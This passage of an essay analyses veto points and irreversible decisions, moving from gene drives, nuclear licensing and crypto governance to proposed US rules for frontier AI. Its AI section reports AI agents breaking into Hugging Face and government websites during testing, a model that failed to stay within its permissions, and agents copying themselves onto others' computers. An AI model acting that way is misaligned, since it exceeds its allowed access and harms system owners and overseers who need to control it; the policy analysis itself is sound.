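Bostrom and Ord concede that the reversal test works less well for large changes. It is also hard to apply to the many irreversible steps that are all-or-nothing. A gene drive, for example, spreads an altered gene through a wild population. It is either released or not, so nobody can compare a small change with one in the opposite direction.

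Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, criticises the strongest form of the precautionary principle, which puts the burden of proof on whoever creates a risk and calls for regulation even without evidence that harm is likely. He argues that it "leads in no direction at all" because inaction creates risks too. For example, forbidding a dam avoids flooding a valley but may mean burning more coal. His objection defeats a blanket rule in favour of the status quo, but it does not refute the value of waiting, because the calculation of that value already includes the losses from delay.

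### Four conditions

Veto points' bias toward the status quo helps when a step is irreversible, waiting brings information, the status quo can last in the meantime, and the veto applies to the irreversible step itself.

| Change to the example | Act now | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2 | 5.4 |
| Reversing a bad outcome costs only 1 | 5.6 | 5.4 |
| Waiting brings no information | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| The status quo gets worse by 5 during the wait | 1.2 | 0.4 |
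| Someone else takes the step next year regardless | 1.2 | 1.1 |

Most ordinary laws are reversible, because a legislature can repeal them. But veto points make repeal harder, so new laws are closer to permanent in a country with many of them. Part of the reason such a country needs to be cautious before passing a law is that its own veto points make the law harder to correct. A country with one veto player has more room to experiment because it can repeal laws more easily.

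Some information comes only from trying a step on a small scale, and vetoing the trial then removes the reason for waiting, which is to learn more. It therefore makes sense to require the strictest approval before wide release and to make contained experiments easier to approve. Waiting can be worthwhile even when the chance of learning is low. In the example, waiting is better than acting now if the year's research has more than about a 3% chance of settling the question.

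This defense of vetoes also depends on the status quo lasting while the veto is in force. In March 1979 a federal judge barred *The Progressive*, a Wisconsin magazine, from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. Its staff had pieced the information together because they thought nuclear secrecy was harming public debate, and other people could do the same. In September a newspaper printed similar information, the government dropped its case, and the magazine published the article. The judge's veto had delayed disclosure by six months, but it could not restrain people who were not part of the case.

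Climate change shows that a misplaced veto can protect an irreversible process from interference. Anyone may burn coal until a law restricts it, so the default rule permits the step that nobody can easily reverse, and the veto points in Congress apply to the restriction rather than to the burning. The Waxman–Markey bill died in the Senate, and carbon dioxide in the air rose from about 388 parts per million in 2009 to about 425 in 2024, though one country's law would have changed that figure only slightly.

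The argument reverses if the status quo is heading for disaster. Suppose doing nothing will certainly bring a loss of 12. The worst result of the step is then no worse than the result of refusing it, so the step is worth taking even with only a 10% chance of success. A dying patient who tries an unproven drug is in this position, as was Poland under the liberum veto.

Leaders who want to escape a veto have a reason to say that disaster is near, as Trump did when he declared emergencies to impose his tariffs, so the people who hold the veto should check the claim. A real danger usually leaves evidence that someone outside the leader's circle can examine.

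### The gate in front of nuclear power

American nuclear licensing began with a good case for caution, since a reactor accident can leave land uninhabitable for generations, as the one at Chernobyl did in 1986. In the early 1970s the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power. Congress separated the two jobs by creating the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which opened in 1975. A utility needed a permit to build a reactor and, years later, a licence to run it. After a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in March 1979, the NRC stopped issuing operating licences for nearly a year and ordered changes to plants still under construction.

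The NRC approved no new reactor construction between 1978 and 2012. Licensing was not the only cause. Utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1973, largely because electricity demand grew more slowly than forecast while interest rates and construction costs rose sharply. Dozens of reactors ordered earlier started up in the 1980s.

The two-step procedure added to the damage because the veto on operation came after the company had spent its money. The Shoreham plant on Long Island cost about $6 billion. In 1983 Suffolk County decided that it could not evacuate the area safely after an accident, and the county and the state then refused to join emergency planning. The NRC granted a full licence in April 1989, but by then the owner had agreed with the state to close the plant, which never ran commercially. Building the plant was the irreversible step for the owner,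 so the objection should have come before construction.

In 1989 the NRC created a single licence covering both construction and operation. The American Action Forum, a think tank, counts only two reactors that became operational in nearly 40 years under the previous rules, excluding plants whose construction began in the 1970s. Both are at the Vogtle plant in Georgia. The NRC took about four years to license them. Construction took more than a decade and cost about $35 billion, over twice the original estimate, so the review accounted for the smaller part of the delay.

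Waiting taught the regulators little about new designs, because engineers learn about them mainly by building and running them. France, which built a few standard designs repeatedly, started up more than 50 reactors between 1977 and 1999. The status quo in the United States also changed, because utilities burned coal instead. Lucas Henneman and colleagues (2023) linked fine particles from American coal plants to about 460,000 deaths among older people between 1999 and 2020. Reactors would have replaced only some of those plants. But the NRC's safety standard did not count deaths from the plant that ran in a reactor's place. Sunstein criticizes strong precaution for ignoring this kind of risk.

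Congress and the president have since set deadlines for nuclear licensing. According to Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine, the ADVANCE Act of 2024 requires the NRC to finish public hearings within two years of accepting an application. President Trump's order of May 2025 went further. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Directs Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025), the order gives the agency 18 months to decide on new reactors and 12 months to decide whether existing ones can keep operating, and tells it to balance safety against the benefits of nuclear energy. The order also gave the agency 18 months to rewrite its rules. Nuclear News' *NRC provides timeline update on rules, meeting EO deadline* (2026) reported in March that officials expected to finish by the November 23 deadline.

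Some of the changes remove obstacles that had little to do with safety. The old rules were written for reactors cooled by ordinary water, so companies with other designs had to seek exemptions from requirements that did not fit them. The NRC says the new rules it adopted in March 2026 end this need for exemptions for any type of reactor.

Other reforms speed up the hearings at which opponents can challenge a licence. National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) describes a rule of November 3 that sorts contested cases by complexity. The hardest usually get an 18-month schedule and others a 12-month one. The simplest get about six months, according to The Vanguard USA's *NRC sets six-month limit for some contested hearings* (2026). Hearings used to wait until the agency's staff had finished their technical review, and often took years. They will now start soon after the agency accepts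 that an objection deserves a hearing. Opponents can still be heard, but they lose much of their power to win by delay, as many plaintiffs under CEQA did.

Setting a deadline does not provide enough staff to do the reviews. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD data* reports that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission is losing staff faster than usual, and that the White House budget for 2027 would cut nearly 200 more full-time posts. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told senators in May that the agency had lost its most experienced people. Rushing a reactor review could lead to the same kind of mistake as rushing a drug review, with consequences that last much longer.

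An October 2026 rule lets companies reuse test results from reactors that the Energy and Defense Departments sponsored. The NRC says it will still judge safety independently, but the Union of Concerned Scientists and other critics doubt it, partly because some of the data may be classified. The critics are also right to worry about the source of the evidence. The Energy Department promotes nuclear power, so relying heavily on its tests would bring back some of the conflict that Congress tried to end when it broke up the Atomic Energy Commission.

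Fixed deadlines are still an improvement on open-ended review, because even a refusal gives a company an answer it can plan around. It will take years to learn whether reviews on the new schedule catch enough mistakes, since no reactor licensed under the new rules is producing power yet.

### Hard to change at the bottom, free at the top

In his December 2021 essay *The bulldozer vs vetocracy political axis*, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, describes a line between two extremes. At the bulldozer end, one person can do something important and risky without asking permission. At the vetocracy end, a disruptive step needs the consent of many different people, any of whom can stop it. Buterin thinks the right position varies, and he suggests asking where in a system vetoes belong, since one layer may need them so that people can act freely on another.

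Bitcoin's rules cap the number of coins at 21 million, and changing the rules takes very wide agreement among users, companies and the operators who process transactions. In 2017 a group of large companies tried to double the amount of data that each batch of transactions could hold, but gave up because too many others objected. People who hold Bitcoin as savings value how hard the rules are to change. Yet anyone can write a Bitcoin wallet or open an exchange without other users' approval. Levitsky and Ziblatt draw a similar constitutional line between basic rights and ordinary laws.

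A harmful act on the free layer can still create pressure to change the protected one. In June 2016 a thief exploited a flaw in the DAO, an investment fund built on Ethereum, and took ether worth about $50 million. The fund's code blocked withdrawal of the ether for several weeks, while users argued over whether to rewrite Ethereum's transaction history, which was supposed to be permanent. In July most of them did so and returned the money, while a minority refused and kept the old version running as Ethereum Classic. Without the built-in wait, the thief could have sold the ether before anyone had agreed on a response.

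## Advanced AI: which status quo do vetoes protect?

The wait built into the DAO's code gave its users time to agree on a response, but American law imposes no wait before a company releases a new AI model. Developers may train and release models until a law forbids it, just as they could with a new kitchen gadget. According to The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, President Trump's Executive Order 14409 rules out requiring a licence before a model's release.

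Under this default, a senator who blocks an AI bill preserves existing law and, with it, the developer's freedom to proceed. An official who could stop a company from training or releasing a model would preserve the conditions people live under, which a new model can change even if the law stays the same. Both could say they were defending the status quo. As with coal, the veto points in Congress obstruct the restriction and not the activity, so someone who values them as a guard against rash and irreversible steps has no general reason to welcome a blocked AI bill.

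The distinction matters most for frontier models, the most capable ones at any given time. Training a model produces a set of numbers, called weights, that determine how it behaves. A developer can keep the weights on its own computers and sell access that it can later withdraw. If it publishes the weights instead, anyone can run a copy, and nobody can undo the release.

### What the Senate and the states blocked

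In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Supporters did not want developers to face 50 different sets of rules. Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, tied the moratorium to federal broadband money so that it could stay in the budget bill, which needed only a simple majority. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, agreed with him on a five-year version, then withdrew her support. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. Cruz himself voted to remove it, so not all 99 senators disliked the idea.

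That vote preserved the states' power to legislate, which lets supporters of an AI rule go around Congress. A rule that fails in 49 states can still pass in one. If that state is California, where most of the largest American developers have their headquarters, the rule reaches much of the industry.

Opponents of state AI laws also looked for a way around the vetoes. LawAI's *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws* (2025) reports that in November 2025 congressional Republicans tried to add a ban on state AI rules to the annual defence bill, which Congress always passes. That attempt also failed. In December President Trump signed an executive order telling the attorney general to challenge state AI laws and threatening to withhold some federal grants. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reports that six months later the White House had given no sign that it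 had sued a state or withheld any money, and state lawmakers had introduced more AI bills than the year before.

The states have used their power cautiously. In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most expensive models to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes and to be able to shut the models down. A year later he signed a milder law, which requires large developers to publish safety protocols and report serious incidents. New York passed a similar law. In 2026 Illinois legislators approved, almost unanimously, a bill that would also require developers to hire an independent auditor to check whether they follow their own policies. Under all three measures, developers can still release a model without anyone's permission.

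In Utah, a letter from the White House was enough to stop an AI bill. HB 286, by the Republican Doug Fiefia, would have required the largest developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. It cleared a House committee without dissent. In February 2026 the White House wrote to the Utah Senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed", and the bill died in the Senate (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). Fiefia then beat a sitting state senator in a primary by 69.5% to 30.5%, so opposing the White House on AI evidently did not turn Republican voters against him.

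In September 2026 two US senators tried to pass AI bills by unanimous consent, a procedure that skips committees and debate but lets any senator stop a bill by objecting. John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, wanted to require anyone selling an advanced model to build in a shutdown switch, with the company rather than the government deciding when to use it. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected. Anews, a Turkish news site, reports that Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a switch into software that analyses prescriptions. He proposed a bipartisan committee to study the risks instead, but Kennedy rejected this as another delay.

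On September 29 Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, made the same request for a bill to create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department. Developers of frontier models would have to give the board access to a new model at least 45 days before its release and report safety incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if an incident posed an imminent threat to national security. Cruz objected that the bill gave the board and the department too much authority and said he would prefer a role for "independent judges", according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). He also wanted any federal standard to deal with the patchwork of state laws. That same day Trump and technology executives signed a voluntary statement at the White House that makes each company responsible for developing its own technology safely.

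| Date | Proposal | Who stopped it | What stayed in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | California's SB 1047 | Governor Newsom | Developers' freedom from a duty to prevent catastrophes |
| July 2025 | Federal moratorium on state AI laws | The Senate, by 99 to 1 | States' power to regulate developers |
| February 2026 | Utah's HB 286 | The Utah Senate, after the White House letter | Developers' freedom to keep safety plans private |
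| September 2026 | Shutdown switches | Rand Paul | Developers' freedom to sell models without one |
| September 2026 | Access 45 days before release | Ted Cruz | Developers' freedom to release a model the government has not seen |

Four of these five vetoes protected the developers' freedom to proceed, and the fifth preserved the states' chance to limit that freedom. None blocked a model, because no American official has the power to do so.

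A senator who refuses unanimous consent has a much weaker veto than a Polish deputy had, because the objection blocks only the shortcut and the bill can still go through a committee. Cruz's objection mattered more than Paul's because Cruz's committee handles such bills. He was also negotiating one with the majority leader, John Thune, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that morning that those talks had stalled, and Cruz said any committee vote would have to wait until after the November election.

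Veto points don't deserve all the blame. None of the September 2026 bills reached a vote, so nobody knows whether any had a majority. Party control doesn't explain the inaction either. *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (Hickok and Rotenberg, 2026) points out that bills on deceptive election material, high-risk AI systems and personal data also failed when Democrats ran the Senate, despite support in both parties. Hickok and Rotenberg partly blame Chuck Schumer's 2023 decision to hold nine AI forums behind closed doors, which left the press and public with little understanding of the proposals.

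### Bad laws and late laws

The senators who blocked these bills had reasons that Madison would have recognized. Congress would be writing rules for a technology that few members understand, at a moment of alarm, and the rules would be hard to repeal. Companies that had adapted to the rules might defend them to keep out newcomers, as the airlines did for 40 years. Paul's question about doctors is fair, since a loosely worded duty could cover thousands of harmless products.

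The bills' technical definitions could quickly become outdated. Several of the bills apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of computing. Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal sets the threshold at 10²⁵ basic calculations, roughly what OpenAI used to train GPT-4. By mid-2025 Epoch AI, a research group, had counted more than 30 models of that size. Developers also keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing. A fixed threshold therefore covers more and more ordinary models while missing some capable small ones, a form of the drift that erodes the minimum wage. Sanders's bill would let an official adjust the number every year, which would help but would also give one person the power to decide which companies the law covers.

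Supporters of legislation reply that waiting has already produced the alarm that opponents fear. By late September 2026, according to The New Indian Express' *Trump touts AI self-regulation at tech leaders meet*, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, reached the websites of three federal agencies and tried to reach an Australian government site. An agent is an AI system that carries out a series of actions on its own. Congress passed no AI legislation that summer. Warner told the Associated Press that Congress never acts "until we have a holy heck moment", as quoted in Stanciuc (2026), *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*. If he is right, senators who block a modest bill in a calm period make it more likely that Congress will write a sweeping one soon after a disaster, as it did with the Patriot Act.

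Cruz said that Congress must not legislate hastily. His warning applies to Warner's bill, which did not yet have a number and had not been through a committee. It applies less well to the FRONTIER Act, a House bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. They published a draft in early June 2026 and the bill itself in late July. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an online forum post, argues that the changes between the draft and the bill reflect seven weeks of real work rather than a weekend of panic, although the bill came out within days of the news about Hugging Face.

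An expiry date would partly address the worry that bad rules will last. If a law lapsed after three years, Congress would have to reconsider it once it knew more, but developers could then end a good law by blocking its renewal.

Congress can repeal a bad AI law, though slowly and with difficulty, but it can't recall published model weights or an agent that has copied itself to other people's computers. This is a reason to act early on the few steps that nobody can reverse. It is not a reason for early rules on chatbots in shops or software that sorts job applications, where courts and legislators can correct mistakes later.

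### Who would hold the gate

The proposals for vetoes over models differ in who holds the veto, how long it can delay a model and who can overrule it.

Sanders's Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493) is the most drastic. Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced it in the House. The Standard reports that the bill would create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Until the department was fully staffed and had written its safety rules, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune (train further) a model above the computing threshold, or deploy one not yet released. Read literally, the pause would stop a developer from retraining such a model to remove a dangerous flaw.

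This pause has no end date, so inaction would prolong it. The president would nominate the department's head, subject to Senate confirmation. A president who left the post empty would extend the pause even if he disliked it, and senators who liked the pause could extend it by refusing to confirm anyone. Similarly, the Export-Import Bank for years could not approve large loans because it lacked enough confirmed board members.

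The draft by Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar would give developers a legal duty to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks and would let the government block the release of certain unsafe models. A company could challenge the decision in federal court. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays these terms from Reuters, whose sources were Senate aides and people close to the talks. The senators had published no text and were still arguing over how much power the government should have and who should run the tests.

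The FRONTIER Act has the most detailed gate. The Commerce Secretary could order a developer to suspend or limit a model's development, release or internal use after finding that the model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order would last about 45 days and a final one up to 90 days, with renewals, according to PolicyRisk's *HR 9925*. The *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), a summary by Trahan's office, says that the developer could demand a quick hearing at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and then go to the federal courts in Washington, and that Congress would receive a copy of every order. *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) sets its threshold at 10²⁶ calculations and counts later training toward the total, so a developer could not stay below it by training a model in stages.

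| Gate | Who holds it | Longest delay | Who can overrule it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause in S. 5493 | The law itself, until the new department is ready | No fixed limit | Congress, by passing another law |
| Thune–Cruz–Klobuchar draft | The federal government (agency not settled) | Not published | Federal courts |
| FRONTIER Act order | Commerce Secretary | About 45 days, then up to 90, renewable | The Secretary, after a hearing, or federal courts |
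| Company's release decision | The company's leaders | As long as they choose | The same leaders |
| Embedded evaluators | Nobody | None | Not applicable |

If officials do nothing, S. 5493 keeps a model off the market, while the FRONTIER Act and, as far as its terms are known, the Senate draft let it go ahead. The latter two resemble American drug law before 1962, which kept thalidomide off the market because Frances Kelsey was willing to object.

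The Commerce Secretary may be less willing. The Secretary serves a president who said in September 2026 that he would "never stifle" AI, according to Mint's *Trump vows to never stifle AI as he gathers with tech executives*. The act would also make the Secretary's order the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. That would give this entire federal power to one veto player, who belongs to the president's party. Under another president, the same clause might seem a sensible way to keep several agencies from blocking the same model for different reasons.

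So far, only the companies' own checks have stopped models. In late September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after it failed internal safety tests. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its permissions. The decision was costly, and it shows that a company can hold back its own product without a law requiring it. But the people who held the veto also wanted to sell the model, and they can reverse their decision whenever they like.

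Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it changed the policy, and Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that it would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. The reasoning has some merit, since a developer that stops alone may only hand the lead to a less careful one. But the promise now gives the least protection when competition is fiercest, which is also when a company is most tempted to cut corners. Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat who supports Warner's bill, asked on the Senate floor whether companies heading for the largest share offerings in history would put safety ahead of their value.

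In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that independent evaluators work inside AI companies. Anthropic committed itself to this, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Such evaluators could see things that outsiders can't. But unless the companies also let them stop a model, they can be overruled, as the FDA's advisers were on aducanumab. They may be most useful for giving evidence to someone who does hold a veto, since the Commerce Secretary could hardly justify an order at a hearing without knowing what was happening inside the company.

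### Where the gate should stand

A veto can protect against an irreversible step only if it covers that step, which rules out more of these proposals than one might expect. Most of the public argument is about release, but OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face while OpenAI was still testing them. A 45-day wait before release would not have prevented that. The FRONTIER Act does better because its orders can cover development and internal use, but its trigger may still be too high. The June draft defined a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A break-in at one company might not qualify, even if it were the best available warning of something worse.

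Kennedy's shutdown switch has the opposite problem. A developer can switch off a model that runs on its own computers, but once the weights are public, it can't switch off the copies other people run. Read strictly, Kennedy's bill might therefore amount to a ban on selling advanced models with public weights, which he did not claim to be proposing.

Waiting brings information if somebody uses the time to test the model. OpenAI learned enough from its own tests to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra. A blanket pause on training brings less information because it leaves no new model to test. Researchers could still study older models, but S. 5493 would also stop them from modifying the large ones, which many safety experiments require. An exemption for contained research would remove much of this problem.

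The most disputed condition is that the status quo would last. House Speaker Mike Johnson, a Republican, told Fox Business Network that a moratorium would make the United States "lose the race to China". Trump said the race would have no second place.

In the earlier example of an irreversible step, acting now was worth 1.2 on average. Waiting a year was worth 5.4, or only about 1.1 if a rival took the step next year regardless. If the chance that the rival does so is p, waiting is worth about 5.4 − 4.3p, which is more than 1.2 unless p is above 97%. The mere possibility that a rival will go ahead is therefore a weak reason not to wait. People who make the race argument also have to show that being overtaken is a loss in itself.

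| Extra loss from being overtaken | Waiting is better if the rival's chance of going ahead is below |
|---|---|
| 0 | 97% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 29% |
| 20 | 17% |

Johnson and Trump evidently think this extra loss is very large. People who want a pause tend to think it is small compared with the harm from a model that nobody controls, which would hurt both countries whoever built it. Nobody can measure either well, but governments can change them. An agreement would lower the chance that China goes ahead, though Trump has shown little interest in anything beyond the channel for reporting AI incidents that the two countries set up in September 2026. He asked why he would want to do more while his country was ahead.

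The length of the delay also matters. Epoch AI estimated in early 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by about seven months on average since 2023. If the gap is still that large, a 45-day wait would use up about a fifth of the lead, a provisional and a final FRONTIER Act order together would use up nearly two-thirds, and an open-ended pause could use up all of it.

Open-weight models are a second limit on what a gate can achieve. Epoch estimated in late 2025 that the best of them were about three months behind the frontier. If that still holds, anyone could download a similar model roughly three months after a veto on one company's model, unless the rule also covers the open model, whose developer may be in China. That delay can still be useful, because software companies could repair weaknesses that the new model can find and officials could learn what to look for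 in later models. When several developers can each release a similar model, the unilateralist's curse also applies, and the least cautious of them determines the release date.

Chip controls could lengthen the lead over China that gives the United States time to wait, and companies already need the Commerce Department's permission to sell the most advanced chips there. In November 2026 members of both parties tried to tighten these controls through the defence bill, with support from Johnson and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries. So the officials who reject licences for models accept them for chips. That is consistent if they are worried about the race with China, but not if they object to licensing itself.

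Delay also means lost benefits, as it does with drugs. Better models may help people find treatments, write software or run small businesses, and patients who would have gained from an earlier model do not get the lost time back. A short fixed wait limits the loss. If every model arrived 45 days late and developers did not slow down their work on the next one, users would stay 45 days behind. During an open-ended pause, the gap would grow every month. This is a good reason to prefer short waits with a fixed limit, and to require longer ones only when a test has found a specific problem.

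### The power of whoever holds the gate

An official who can stop any frontier model can use that power to reward friends and punish critics. A company that needs the Commerce Secretary's goodwill may hesitate to criticize the president or refuse a government contract. Cruz's preference for independent judges addresses a real danger, whatever his other reasons for objecting to Warner's bill.

The handling of chip exports gives some grounds for this concern. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Commerce agents spent months investigating a major Nvidia customer for suspected smuggling, until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them and the Justice Department took over the case. A spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure. The article also reports that Trump pressed Nvidia's board directly to reinstate its chief executive. Both episodes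 show how closely a company and the officials who license its exports can deal with each other, though neither proves wrongdoing.

Leaving release decisions to the companies also concentrates power, because a few executives then decide alone when to release technology that affects everyone. If they coordinate their decisions, they begin to look like a cartel. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, rejected proposals to exempt AI companies from competition law or let them help write the rules, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*. He supports mandatory testing before release and would make companies pay for damage by agents they had designed recklessly. Liability doesn't require anyone to approve a release, and for ordinary damage it may work better than a veto. It works badly for a catastrophe, because a company can't pay more than it owns and the payment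 comes after the harm.

Madison would divide the power. The FRONTIER Act does some of this by putting the burden of proof on the Secretary, limiting the length of each order and letting a court review it. These safeguards protect against a Secretary who misuses the power, but not against one who wrongly fails to use it. One remedy would be to let a second body, perhaps an independent board whose members serve fixed terms, start a short delay on its own. Either the Secretary or the board could then order a 45-day delay, and a longer one would need both of them or a judge. If one cautious official imposes a delay by mistake, a short one does little harm, but a long one may do a great deal.

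States could provide the same kind of second opinion, which is why the fight over federal preemption of state laws matters so much. The June draft would have overridden state laws on the development of AI models for three years. Brad Carson, head of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said it would turn a floor for state legislation into a ceiling, and 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against it. The July bill narrowed the ban to state laws on risk disclosure, audits and incident reporting, which are also the core of what states have passed. It would have blocked the best remaining way around a Commerce Secretary who was unwilling to act. Supporters can fairly answer that 50 different audit rules would add cost without adding much safety. A federal minimum that let states go further would keep the second opinion, though developers would still have to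 comply with the strictest state.

### What the new Congress could pass

In January 2027 Democrats will take control of the Senate and the House, where they will hold at least 259 of 435 seats. In one exit poll 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The law firm lists more than a dozen proposals, including one by Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, that would let the Homeland Security Secretary order the shutdown of an AI system that causes certain catastrophes. AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026) describes the plans as a sharp shift from a Congress that mostly promoted the industry.

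The veto points will mostly be the same. An ordinary AI bill will need four Republican votes in the Senate as long as the 60-vote rule lasts. Those may be easier to find for a bill on catastrophic risks than for other Democratic priorities, since Hawley, Kennedy and Cruz have all said they want some kind of law. Overriding a Trump veto would take at least 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives. Congress overrode him once in his first term, on the 2021 defence bill, and attaching AI rules to a similar bill may be the best chance of getting them past him. Republicans tried the same route in 2025 to stop the states from making such rules.

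Democrats also have to agree among themselves. Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act to override only weaker state laws and to require audits of AI systems that help build their own successors. Obernolte had not accepted the changes by the end of November. Trahan may go ahead without him, but she would then lose the Republican sponsor who made the bill look passable. John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, has proposed a select committee to bring the work together, according to an Associated Press report on WFTV. Some incoming committee chairs have lobbied against a similar committee in the House because it would take over part of their work, and Cruz said that removing the subject from his committee "makes no sense". Members of Congress who want AI legislation may therefore slow it down to keep their own say over it.

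The states may act before Congress does. In November, Democrats won six more governorships, for a total of 30, and full control of six more state governments. Fiefia will enter the Utah Senate, where his bill died. Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 1047 and the milder California law that followed, will enter the US House. Because 99 senators voted against the moratorium in 2025, his former colleagues in Sacramento are free to try again until Congress passes a law.
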